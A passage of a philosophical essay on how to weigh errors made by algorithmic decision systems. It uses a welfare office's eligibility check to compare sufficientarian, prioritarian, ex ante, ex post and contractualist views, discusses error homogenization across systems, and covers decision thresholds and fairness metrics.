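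Sufficientarians can reply that prioritarians also have to choose a number, the strength of priority γ, and that this choice affects the results just as much. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the line is imprecise, but it is less effective against the complaint that nothing important happens at the line. Someone whose income crosses the line, rising from 799 to 801, has usually not escaped any hardship. The reply works only for thresholds based on something that matters to people, such as the cost of rent and food.

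Crisp's threshold would be of little use to a welfare office. He rejects basic needs as the standard, because compassion can be a reason to give more to poor people whose basic needs are already met. He guesses that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. By that standard, many people in group B and some in group A might have too little, and his view would then treat them much as prioritarianism does. A high threshold makes sufficientarianism hard to distinguish from prioritarianism, while a low one leaves large inequalities above it unaddressed.

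The minimum also has to apply over some period, and Crisp thinks both a whole life and the present moment matter. If Rich has a bad headache today and Poor is always that badly off, Crisp would give a spare cinema ticket to Poor. If Rich is dying in pain, he would buy her pain relief instead of making Poor's life slightly better. On this view, the engineer between jobs has a strong claim if the office's error leaves her hungry, and a weaker one if it only spoils her plans for the month.

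Several thresholds may work better than one. If the office sets one at 500 to cover food and heating and another at 800 to cover rent as well, an error pushes a household in B below 800 and one in C below 500. A count of households pushed below a threshold would then include both, and the office could give more weight to falls below 500. Further thresholds can mark other changes in what people can do, and *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* also considers an upper limit on how much anyone should have. With enough thresholds, however, the weights change almost smoothly, and the result is again close to prioritarianism.

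People can lack things other than income. The wealthy patient whose hospital refuses her the only drug has enough money but too little care. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) therefore describes each person by their levels of several goods, and counts a person as having enough if they reach any one of the accepted combinations. An office might accept either 800 a month, or 500 a month with free and secure housing.

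Basili and colleagues also show how a committee could choose the standard by vote. In the simplest case, three members want minimums of 700, 800 and 1,000, and each likes a proposal less the further it is from their own. A majority will prefer 800 to either alternative. The member who wants 1,000 gains nothing by pretending to want 2,000, because the middle figure is still 800. Such a vote can make a minimum legitimate and hard to manipulate, but the majority may still choose one that a family can't live on. This is more likely if households in group C have no vote.

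### Which rankings are consistent

Economists have recently worked out which sufficientarian rankings are consistent with other plausible conditions. *Haves and Have-Nots* (Chambers and Ye, 2023) begins with four conditions.

1. The ranking can compare any two outcomes, and it never goes round in a circle.
2. If two people swap places, the outcome is neither better nor worse.
3. People who have the same in both outcomes do not affect the comparison.
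4. If everyone has the same and a change to Alice's share makes things worse, no change to Bob's share can make up for any of the damage.

Chambers and Ye prove that only headcounts satisfy all four conditions. Suppose incomes of 450, 700 and 1,000 count as three different levels, each better than the last. Start with everyone on 700 and let Alice fall to 450, which makes things worse. By condition 4, raising Bob from 700 to 1,000 can't help. But raising Bob would help if Alice still had 700, and under condition 3 her income can't affect whether it does. The two conditions therefore contradict each other if there are three levels, so there can be at most two, enough and not enough. Then only the number of people who have enough can matter. The proof does not determine how much is enough.

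Combined with the others, the fourth condition produces the measure that gives no weight to errors in group C, since Alice can keep falling without making the outcome worse. This happens even though the condition sounds like a strict form of concern for the worst off. Anyone who wants shortfalls to matter has to give up at least one condition, and the fourth is the obvious choice because it forbids the office to count any gain to Bob, even if he is hungry too.

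Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker condition, under which Bob's gain may make things better but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. Leximin satisfies this condition, but adding up shortfalls violates it, because if both start at 700, Bob's gain of 100 can outweigh Alice's loss of 10. They also describe a condition from earlier work by Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, which requires that whenever anyone is below the threshold, bringing everyone to exactly the threshold is an improvement. If the threshold is an income of 800, this means that 10,000 households with 3,000 each and one with 790 would be better off overall if they all had 800. Few people could accept that, and adding up shortfalls instead of counting the people below the threshold does not avoid it as long as losses above the threshold count for nothing.

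Basili and colleagues instead start by grading each person as having enough or not. They show that such a grading uses thresholds exactly when it meets three conditions: having more never lowers a person's grade, other people's positions do not affect it, and the standard is the same for everyone. They then give conditions for the headcount and for two shortfall rankings, one that minimises the average gap and one that reduces the largest gap first, then the next largest.

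If gaps are measured in steps of 50 of income, an error adds two steps to the gap in B and six in C, so the average gives an error in C three times the weight. The ranking that starts with the largest gap would put preventing one error in C ahead of preventing all 500 in B, which is as extreme as leximin. All three rankings are consistent, so choosing among them requires a moral argument.

### Comparing the three views

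The table gives the weight of one error under each view. It uses the square root for prioritarianism and a minimum of 800 for the sufficientarian versions. Figures are comparable only within a row.

| View | A | B | C | Prevent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate view | 0.105 | 0.357 | 0.511 | C |
| Prioritarianism | 0.038 | 0.209 | 0.450 | C |
| Sufficientarianism, headcount | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
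| Sufficientarianism, shortfall | 0 | 0.134 | 0.511 | C |
| Sufficientarianism, shift (losses below 800 count five times) | 0.105 | 0.891 | 2.554 | C |

Every view except the headcount would start with group C, but they differ on how much to favour it. An error in C counts 1.4 times as much as one in B on the aggregate view, 2.2 times as much under prioritarianism and 3.8 times as much by the shortfall measure, which leaves out the part of B's loss above 800.

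Priority and sufficiency can also give different answers about which error to prevent. Suppose the office has time to correct only one of two mistakes. The first would cut a household's income from 1,150 a month to 850, and the second would cut another household's from 830 to 780. With the square root, the first error is more than four times as bad as the second, and a prioritarian would correct it even with a γ of 2. Only the second error counts under the headcount and shortfall measures, because only the second household would fall below 800. The shift version in the table gives the same answer as the prioritarian view.

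Which family the office should help first depends on what happens at 800. If rent and food actually cost that much, the second family could lose its flat for lack of 20, and the office should help it first. But in that case the logarithm understated the family's loss, and a prioritarian who counted the eviction could also agree to help it first. If 800 is only a round number in a regulation, the household about to lose 300 has the stronger claim.

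## Judging the risk before an error or the harm after it

Before the welfare office runs its check, nobody knows which households in group C will lose a payment. Each has a 5% risk, so its expected well-being for the month is 0.603, a little below the 0.629 it would have if the office never made mistakes. By the end of the month, 9,500 households are at 0.629 and 500 are at 0.118. Equal error rates can give everyone the same small risk and still leave a few people in serious trouble. One can judge the check *ex ante*, by each household's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or *ex post*, by how the households actually fare.

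Utilitarians get the same total whether they assess people's prospects or their results, because the sum of everyone's expected well-being equals the expected value of total well-being. Prioritarians use a function *g* to give extra weight to losses among the worse off, and their answer depends on whether they apply *g* to prospects or to results. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, gives both formulas, where *w*ᵢₛ is the well-being of person *i* in outcome *s* and *p*ₛ is the probability of that outcome.

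Ex ante value = Σᵢ *g*(Σₛ *p*ₛ*w*ᵢₛ)

Ex post value = Σₛ *p*ₛ Σᵢ *g*(*w*ᵢₛ)

With the square root as *g*, the errors in group C come to 163 ex ante and 225 ex post, while those in group A come to about 19 either way. The earlier ratio of 12 between an error in C and one in A is therefore the ex post figure. The ex ante ratio is 8.8, because that method in effect spreads the harm evenly over all 10,000 households.

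*Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (Bovens, 2014) compares four cases in which a coin toss may decide how two people fare. Average well-being is 0.5 in all of them. The scores again use the square root.

| | Heads | Tails | Ex ante score | Ex post score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distribution | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Fair lottery | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
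| Lucky state | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Favoured person | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

Errors that strike at random resemble the fair lottery, and errors that always strike the same household resemble favouring one person. An ex ante prioritarian ranks the fair lottery as highly as equal distribution, although the lottery is certain to leave someone with nothing. An ex post prioritarian ranks it no higher than favouring one person. Neither formula produces the order in an example Bovens quotes from Chew and Sagi, in which a mother has to divide something between two children. They think she would like equal distribution best, then the lucky state (which avoids envy), then the fair lottery, and would like favouring one child least.

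### Turning down what everyone would choose

Suppose the office could replace the software with interviews. The interviewers make no mistakes, but each household in group C has to spend 20 a month on fares. Each of these households would then have an expected well-being of 0.602, so the software offers every household slightly better prospects. An ex post prioritarian still chooses the interviews, because the 10,000 small losses from fares total 172, less than the 225 from the 500 large losses caused by software errors.

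The main objection to the ex post version is that it conflicts with what Gustafsson calls the weak ex ante Pareto principle, which says that we should not choose an option if everyone has higher expected well-being under another. He shows that such conflicts arise whatever function *g* a prioritarian uses.

Adler accepts the conflict but argues that the principle is less compelling than it looks. The households would all choose the software only because none of them knows who will lose a payment. The office doesn't know either, but it knows that about 500 families will have to live on 450. Adler thinks people should do what they know a fully informed adviser with the same aims would recommend. A prioritarian adviser who could see the names would recommend the interviews whoever the 500 were, so the office can take that advice without seeing the names itself. The software would have to make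 fewer than 384 errors to be the better choice.

Adler's reply works when some people will lose and others won't, but it doesn't help when everyone shares the same fate. Alexandrie (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, discusses a case from the philosopher Toby Ord. Two people can have well-being levels of 36 and 49 for certain, or take a coin toss that leaves both at 4 or both at 100. The toss gives each of them an expected 52 and guarantees equality. An ex post prioritarian who values each person's well-being at its square root scores the toss at 12 and the certain option at 13, and so prefers an unequal result that is worse for both in expectation. A fully informed adviser would recommend the toss if the coin were going to leave both at 100, so the office can't know in advance what the advice would be.

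Adler and Nils Holtug reply that prioritarians don't value equality in itself, so Ord's case need not trouble them more than the original objection does. Alexandrie finds this unsatisfying, since a utilitarian could dismiss any complaint about unfair distribution in the same way. He shows that a third version of prioritarianism gives the right answer in Ord's case. Under this version, each possible outcome is assigned the level of well-being that would be equally good if everyone had it, and options are ranked by the expected value of those levels. The gamble scores 52 and the certain option 42.25.

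The drawback of this version is that its ranking of policies can depend on the welfare of people the decision does not affect. In Adler's example, the ranking of two policies that affect Charles and Deb depends on how well off Ernie is, although Ernie fares the same under both. A welfare office using this method might have to find out how group A was doing before it could compare two policies for group C.

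### Keeping to a plan after the coin has landed

An ex ante prioritarian would choose the software over the interviews, and would never break the weak ex ante Pareto principle in a single choice. Gustafsson argues that ex ante prioritarianism does break this principle over a series of choices. Here is his argument with numbers filled in.

1. Alice and Bob each have a well-being of 100, and a coin toss selects one of them.
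2. After the toss, an official can leave both at 100, or raise the selected person to 140 and lower the other to 64.
3. Before the toss, a plan always to make the change gives each of them an expected 102, while a plan never to make it gives each of them 100.
4. After the toss, no uncertainty remains. The official compares √100 + √100 = 20 with √140 + √64 = 19.8 and leaves things as they are.
5. The official does this however the coin falls, so Alice and Bob both have worse prospects than they could have had.

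The ex ante prioritarian could tell the official to stick to the best plan made before the toss. Gustafsson objects that it is arbitrary which moment counts as the start. Starting from the beginning of time would avoid the arbitrariness, but many of the people concerned might never have existed, and their prospects at that point are unclear. The official would also have to lower someone to 64 for the sake of a person who was already at 100, which is hard to reconcile with giving priority to the worse off.

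If both ex ante and ex post prioritarianism can leave everyone with worse prospects, the ex ante version loses its main advantage. Adler adds that an ex ante prioritarian will sometimes choose a policy that is certain to turn out worse by their own standards.

The ex ante version does better on fairness. In *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, Stefánsson imagines two patients, Annabelle and Beatrice, who are alike in every way that matters. Both will die without a new kidney, and the hospital has only one. An ex post prioritarian sees no difference between tossing a coin and giving Annabelle the kidney, because one patient lives and one dies either way. Stefánsson thinks the coin toss is better, though some philosophers disagree. Beatrice would surely have a complaint if the hospital gave Annabelle the kidney without tossing a coin.

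The ex post method seems the better guide to how bad the errors are, because the office will have to deal with 500 families who are short of money for food, not 10,000 who are all slightly worse off. But fairness also gives the office a reason to care about who was exposed to the risk. If it can't avoid 500 errors, it is worse if they fall on people it could have named beforehand.

### One error rate, different spreads

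A 5% error rate is a household's own risk only if errors are as likely to fall on that household as on any other, and often they aren't. If the software confuses a claimant with someone of the same name, it will probably do so again next year. Suppose the check runs once a year for ten years and each time wrongly stops one payment for 500 of the 10,000 households in group C. The errors may be independent from year to year, or they may be fully persistent and fall on the same 500 households every year.

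| Wrongly stopped payments in ten years | Households, independent errors | Households, persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,987 | 9,500 |
| One | 3,151 | 0 |
| Two | 746 | 0 |
| Three to nine | 115 | 0 |
| Ten | 0 | 500 |

Over the decade, independent errors affect about 40% of the households at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401), while persistent errors affect only 5% of them, ten times each. In both cases, a yearly audit would report a 5% error rate, and the total over the decade is 5,000 errors.

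On the aggregate view, the two patterns are equally bad if every error does the same damage. Giving priority to people with worse lives overall makes little difference, because even ten bad months are a small part of the 120 months in ten years. When we take the square root of each household's total well-being over that period, persistent errors score 150 and independent ones 147.

Savings make a much larger difference. Suppose each household starts with 600, enough to replace two payments, and never rebuilds the savings it spends. Over the decade, independent errors leave households unable to replace about 126 payments, compared with 4,000 for persistent errors. A utilitarian who considers savings therefore has a strong reason to worry about persistence.

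Persistence also weakens any defence based on equal risk. In the first year, the office can tell a household that its risk was the same as everyone else's, but it can't honestly say so after wrongly stopping that household's payment three years running. An auditor can detect the problem only by following the same households over time. About 5% of the households wrongly flagged this year will be wrongly flagged again next year if errors are independent, and all of them will be if errors are fully persistent.

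### When every provider makes the same mistake

Errors can also repeat across systems, which takes away a person's alternatives, the other ways of getting what they need without too much hardship. Suppose a household whose payment has stopped can normally borrow 300 from a lender whose software wrongly refuses 5% of applicants. If the lender's errors are independent of the office's, about 25 of the 10,000 households in group C suffer both. If the lender uses the office's software, all 500 households whose payments the office wrongly stopped are also refused the loan, although each system still has an error rate of 5%.

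Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this *outcome homogenization* and measure it with a ratio:

homogenization = share of people whom every system fails ÷ product of the systems' failure rates.

Independent errors give a ratio of 1. In the example with the lender, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.0025, or 20.

They also tested whether shared training data increases it. They trained models for several prediction tasks on 1,000 German credit records and a US census survey of 3.6 million people, using either the same people's records for every model or separate samples. Over 25 runs, models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, although error rates were almost identical. The overlap was greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could easily miss it. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects.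 On photographs of faces, models built on a shared one were less likely to fail the same people than models trained from scratch.

Commercial systems show the same tendency. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine of them on eleven datasets. Three systems judged the sentiment of texts, three recognised emotions in faces, and three interpreted spoken commands. On every dataset, the three systems for that task failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of recordings, the three speech systems had failure rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three were wrong on 12.9%.

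Improvements to the systems did not help these cases much. When one system improved, on average only 10% of its gains came on items that both of the others got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its possible gains. Human judgement is not a sure remedy either. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two models on 656 images of skin lesions, the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. Toups and colleagues found that differences in difficulty between cases explained only part of the overlap.

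Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied records of 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers, all screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play a set of online games, and pymetrics reuses their results for further applications over the next 330 days. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants every company rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce.

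They then ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and each applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. Within a plausible range, applicants would need to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected from all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. These figures measure rejections rather than errors, because the data do not show who would have done the job well.

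Switching to better models may not give people the alternatives they lack. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds, across ten families of language models, that the later stages of training make models agree more about job applicants and are associated with fewer callbacks for older applicants. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes training a set of models to reduce the chance that they all fail the same person, instead of only reducing each model's error rate.

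Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), ask what is wrong with arbitrary exclusion when it involves no discrimination. They argue that one employer who rejects people for arbitrary reasons does not usually wrong them, but that arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same rule is used so widely that it shuts a person out of a broad range of opportunities. They consider adding some randomness as one remedy, so that different decision-makers reject different people.

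In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that a shared algorithm does not increase the number of people who miss out if the number of places is fixed. When 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, whether the employers use one ranking or ninety. The number of rankings affects only who those ten are. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct.

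Hedden and Raghavan are largely right about jobs, and the same reasoning applies to donated kidneys. It doesn't apply to most loans, diagnoses or benefits, because a lender who accepts one sound borrower need not refuse another. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that if every decision-maker accepts everyone above a fixed score, more people are accepted when the algorithms differ. They consider a fixed threshold unrealistic for hiring, but the welfare office and the lender use one. For the welfare office, the best response to a persistent error is still to correct the claimant's record, since randomness would only pass the error on to someone else.

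### Small savings for many and a grave loss for a few

According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel has since argued in an unpublished manuscript that people whom every firm excludes could reasonably reject the system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. The argument draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, which holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Objections have to come from individuals, so a group can't add up its members' small complaints.

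Scanlon's best-known example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is the Transmitter Room. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his.

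Suppose that replacing careful caseworkers with the automated check saves 1 for each of 3 million taxpayers with incomes like those in group A, and causes the 500 errors in group C. The gains in well-being total 1,000 and the losses 255, so on the aggregate view the office should use the software. An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root reaches the same conclusion, by 352 to 225. A contractualist who judges by results compares one household's loss with one taxpayer's gain. The loss is about 1,500 times as large, so the contractualist would keep the caseworkers even if there were a billion taxpayers.

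Applied strictly, this reasoning forbids too much. Workers are sometimes badly hurt while building and repairing transmitters, and few people would give up television to prevent that. Johann Frick therefore defends *ex ante contractualism* in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He compares people's complaints by looking at their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a lasting disability. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and otherwise fails. Frick would choose the second vaccine because it gives every child better prospects, although about 1,000 will die. He would not choose it if doctors knew beforehand which 1,000 children it would fail.

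On Frick's view, the taxpayers' saving still can't justify the check, because before it runs, a household in group C has an expected loss of 0.026 units of well-being, about 77 times what a taxpayer gains. But his view does support the software over the interviews, because the households that run the risk also save the fares.

That justification weakens as soon as the software produces its list. Frick holds that when a policy has several stages, each stage must be justifiable to the people it affects, given what is known by then. In the welfare office's first district, 40% of the flagged households were eligible, so once a household is flagged, the office has to justify stopping its payment at a 40% risk of error instead of 5%. If a phone call would settle whether the household is eligible, the office has no good excuse for not making one.

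Ex ante contractualism can also give too much weight to people we can already identify. Stefánsson describes a miner who will die underground unless the company rescues him. The money for the rescue could instead improve safety for 100 other miners, raising each one's chance of never having a fatal accident from 98% to 98.98%. The expected number of deaths is the same either way. Stefánsson would rescue the trapped man. An ex ante contractualist can explain why, since the trapped man stands to gain 98 percentage points and each of the others less than one.

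But without the safety measures, about one more of the 100 miners will probably die, and that miner will lose just as much. It is hard to see why his death should matter less because nobody yet knows who he is. A welfare office that always put known victims first could spend its whole budget on claimants who had already complained and never repair the software, even though the repair might prevent many more losses of the same size.

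Alex Voorhoeve proposes a middle course, *limited aggregation*, in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). Smaller claims can add up only if each is serious enough to be relevant to the strongest claim on the other side. On his view, a smaller claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's larger one. Someone might be allowed to save their own legs instead of a stranger's life, but not to let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

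By this test, the taxpayers' savings do not count, since nobody could decently keep 1 if that left a family with 450 to live on for a month. A household in group A that loses 300 has a better claim, about a fifth as strong as that of a household in C. If that is strong enough to be relevant, the office may prevent 500 errors in A even if this leads to a few more in C. Limited aggregation therefore fits two common judgements that are otherwise hard to combine, namely that tiny savings should not outweigh a family's food and that 500 moderate losses can outweigh one severe loss.

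It has an awkward consequence when there are more than two options, because an option that the office doesn't take can change its choice between the other two. Suppose the savings are relevant to a loss in A but not to one in C, and there are enough taxpayers to outweigh the errors in A. If the office can only take the savings or prevent the errors in A, it should take the savings. If it could also use the money to prevent a few errors in C, the savings would become irrelevant, and the office might then have to prevent the errors in A, provided there were enough of them to outweigh those in C.

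In practice, much depends on what the office does with the money. It could use the 3 million to make 10,000 extra payments of 300 to households in group C, instead of returning it to taxpayers one unit at a time. Each of those households has a claim comparable to that of a family whose payment the office wrongly stopped. A contractualist would still ask whether the office could afford the phone calls as well.

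## Setting decision thresholds when errors cost people different amounts

The welfare office's check gives each household a probability of being ineligible, and somebody has to choose the *decision threshold*, which is how high that probability must be before the office stops a payment. Raising the threshold spares some eligible households from losing payments by mistake, but it also lets more ineligible households keep theirs. If wrongly stopping a payment does more harm in group C than in group A, the office has a reason to set a higher threshold for C.

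### Finding the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a household is ineligible, *b* the benefit of rightly stopping its payment, and *c* the harm of wrongly stopping it.

1. If the office stops the payment, it has a chance *p* of gaining *b* and a chance 1 − *p* of causing the loss *c*.
2. The expected gain is therefore *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*.
3. Leaving the payment alone counts as zero.
4. So stopping is better in expectation when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *b*).

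*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a more general version that assigns a separate value to each of the four possible results.

We can apply the formula by taking the harm of a wrong stop in group A as the unit, so that *c* is 1 there, and assuming that *b* is 1 in every group. The assumption about *b* would be about right if the 300 saved went back in small sums to taxpayers who live as group A does. Then *c* is 3.4 in group B and 4.8 in group C on the aggregate view, or 5.6 and 12 for a prioritarian who uses the square root.

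| Threshold | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian weights | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Prioritarian weights | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

A larger benefit lowers all the thresholds. If a correct stop saves five months of payments and the office corrects a wrong one after a month, *b* is 5, and the utilitarian thresholds fall to 0.17, 0.40 and 0.49. The benefit can also differ between people with the same predicted risk. Narayanan describes two students who are equally likely to leave college. Counselling would help the one who might leave because he is struggling much more than the one who might leave to start a company.

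The office also has to decide whether to count an ineligible household's loss. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example of pretrial detention, jail harms a defendant equally whether or not he would have committed a crime. The threshold is then the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime, so if the benefit is twice the harm, a judge should detain a defendant whose probability of committing a crime is at least 50%. If the welfare office used this formula and valued the money from a correct stop at 2, group A's threshold would still be 0.50, but a household in group B loses 3.4, so no degree of certainty would justify stopping a payment there. The office would in effect be rewriting the eligibility rules. A legislature should consider that loss when it writes the rules, but an office that applies them can reasonably leave it out.

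### Unequal error rates by design

Suppose each group also contains 1,000 ineligible households, and the check produces the same scores in all three groups.

| Predicted probability of being ineligible | Ineligible households | Eligible households |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 5 |
| 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 65% | 130 | 70 |
| 55% | 495 | 405 |
| Below 50% | 250 | 9,500 |

With a threshold of 0.50 for everyone, the office makes 500 wrong stops in each group, as before. The utilitarian thresholds produce very different results.

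| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Eligible households that lose a payment | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Ineligible households missed | 250 | 875 | 955 |
| False negative rate | 25% | 87.5% | 95.5% |

A prioritarian would set C's threshold at 0.92, above every score in the table, and so would not stop any payments there based on the software's score alone.

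Weighing the harm properly can require unequal error rates, even when, as here, the base rates are the same in all three groups and the check distinguishes eligible from ineligible households equally well in each. An auditor who wanted equal error rates would reject the separate thresholds, because equal rates would require a single threshold. In units of group A's loss, the separate thresholds produce a net gain of 311. The best single threshold, 0.80, produces a net gain of only 144, and the old threshold of 0.50 produces a net loss of about 2,370.

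### The dispute over equal error rates

Long would accept this conclusion. In his view, a fair procedure uses its thresholds to give proper weight to the interests of everyone it puts at risk. If errors are worse for one group, that group's threshold may have to be higher. Equalising false positive rates also requires different thresholds whenever base rates differ, even if errors harm everyone equally.

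Long illustrates the problem with a lecturer who marks papers from two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The lecturer gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and in each section 80% of the Bs are correct. Two of the 20 students who deserve an A in section 1 (10%) therefore get a B, as do four of the 10 in section 2 (40%). Filbert, one of the four, complains that he would have been safer in section 1. Long replies that the lecturer would have marked him the same way there.

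1. A higher false positive rate in your group gives you no reason to wish you belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to their group.
3. If nobody can complain of this, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair to the group.

The first step is the doubtful one. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the bank's scores are calibrated, yet it refuses reliable borrowers who live in risky areas. A reliable borrower there has good reason to wish she lived elsewhere. Long can reply that her complaint is about a needlessly crude prediction, but he agrees that unequal false positive rates can be a symptom of an underlying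 problem, so they are worth measuring even if nobody should try to equalise them for their own sake.

In his best example against equalising false positive rates, a high risk score brings a benefit instead of a penalty. Suppose a city uses risk scores to give cash to people who are likely to be rearrested. If Black defendants have a higher rearrest rate, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for them, and fewer of them would get the money.

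Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance of heads and eight have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. If the coins land in the expected proportions, ten of the 20 people in each room get heads, but the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rate is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. The algorithm is not unfair to either room, yet of the eleven statistical tests Hedden considers, it passes only calibration within groups.

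The example shows that fairness does not require equal error rates. But Hedden notes that rooms have no history of oppression, and that failing a fairness test may still be evidence that something is wrong. His argument is also mainly about predictions, so it does not rule out an office using one accurate set of scores for everyone but applying different thresholds.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, defends a limited role for error rates. She argues that the ratio between the false positive rate and the false negative rate can reveal how a system trades one error against the other. Airport security searches many innocent travellers to avoid missing one terrorist, while criminal courts would rather let ten guilty people go than convict one innocent person. It would be plainly wrong to apply the airport's standard to Black defendants and the court's standard to white ones,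 and the COMPAS figures made it look as if something like that was happening.

Hellman admits that the ratio can mislead. If the police arrested the first hundred people they met in the street, nearly all of them would go free, and the ratio would change although the courts' standard had not. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as a reason for officials to check whether their data are biased, and whether a real difference in base rates comes from an earlier injustice that they would make worse.

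In the welfare office, the ratio is 0.2 in group A and about 0.003 in group B, so an auditor would be right to ask why. The office could answer that a wrong stop does 3.4 times as much harm in B. Hellman's reason for using the ratio supports that answer. She wants a system to balance the harms of the two errors in the same way for each group, which produces different ratios when the harms differ between groups.

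Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell are more concerned with how developers achieve equality. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, they imagine software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than white patients. The developers first relabel some Black patients as high risk, choosing those whose "low risk" label was least certain. This catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, the developers can close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk, but this leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patients.

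This is levelling down, which Parfit raised as an objection to valuing equality in itself. It happens because developers usually look for the most accurate model that meets the equality requirement, and changing decisions on uncertain cases in both groups loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both toolkits narrowed the gap partly by worsening results for the better-performing group. Developers tend to report only the size of the gap, so a reader would not notice that one group's results had worsened. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard of performance for every group instead of equalising results.

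### When detention does more harm to some defendants

Long sees many reasons to believe that pretrial detention is worse for Black defendants and Black communities, and he thinks this might justify a higher threshold for detaining Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the same possibility as a hypothesis. In their example, preventing a crime is worth twice the usual harm of detention, so the threshold is a 50% chance of crime. If detention does one and a half times the usual harm to some defendants, their threshold rises to 75%. If it does twice the usual harm, a judge should never detain them. A fairly modest difference in harm can therefore reverse the decision, but neither work gives figures for that difference.

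Zhang argues that each detention does more damage where many people have already been jailed. Long adds that if this is true, a high false positive rate makes every further error worse, which supports a higher threshold.

Long also asks whether a court that counts harm to other people may detain an irritating man more readily because few people will miss him. Counting only the harm to the defendant would avoid this problem, but it would ignore children who lose a parent's care. A better rule would let harm to others raise the threshold above the ordinary level, but never lower it for someone who has no family.

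Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson tried to measure how much jail harms people by asking whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various lengths of time in jail. According to Narayanan, they found that even a short stay is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. If they are right, courts should raise the risk threshold for jailing anyone before arguing about differences between groups.

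### Stereotypes and the law

Group thresholds seem to judge people by the group they belong to. Race, for example, is only a rough proxy for how much an error would harm someone, which was also the problem with Zhang's proposal to lower Black defendants' risk scores.

The objection has less force against the welfare office, which knows each household's income and can calculate separate thresholds. At an income of 2,000, a lost payment does about 1.5 times as much harm as in group A, so the threshold is 0.61. Two households with the same income and predicted risk then get the same decision, whatever their group. The office still generalises, because two households on 2,000 may have different debts, but a single threshold accounts for neither income nor debt.

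Ignoring group membership can also be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who used one cut-off for both would detain some women who were less dangerous than men the judge released. Sex helps to estimate the risk here, whereas income helps to estimate the harm in the welfare office.

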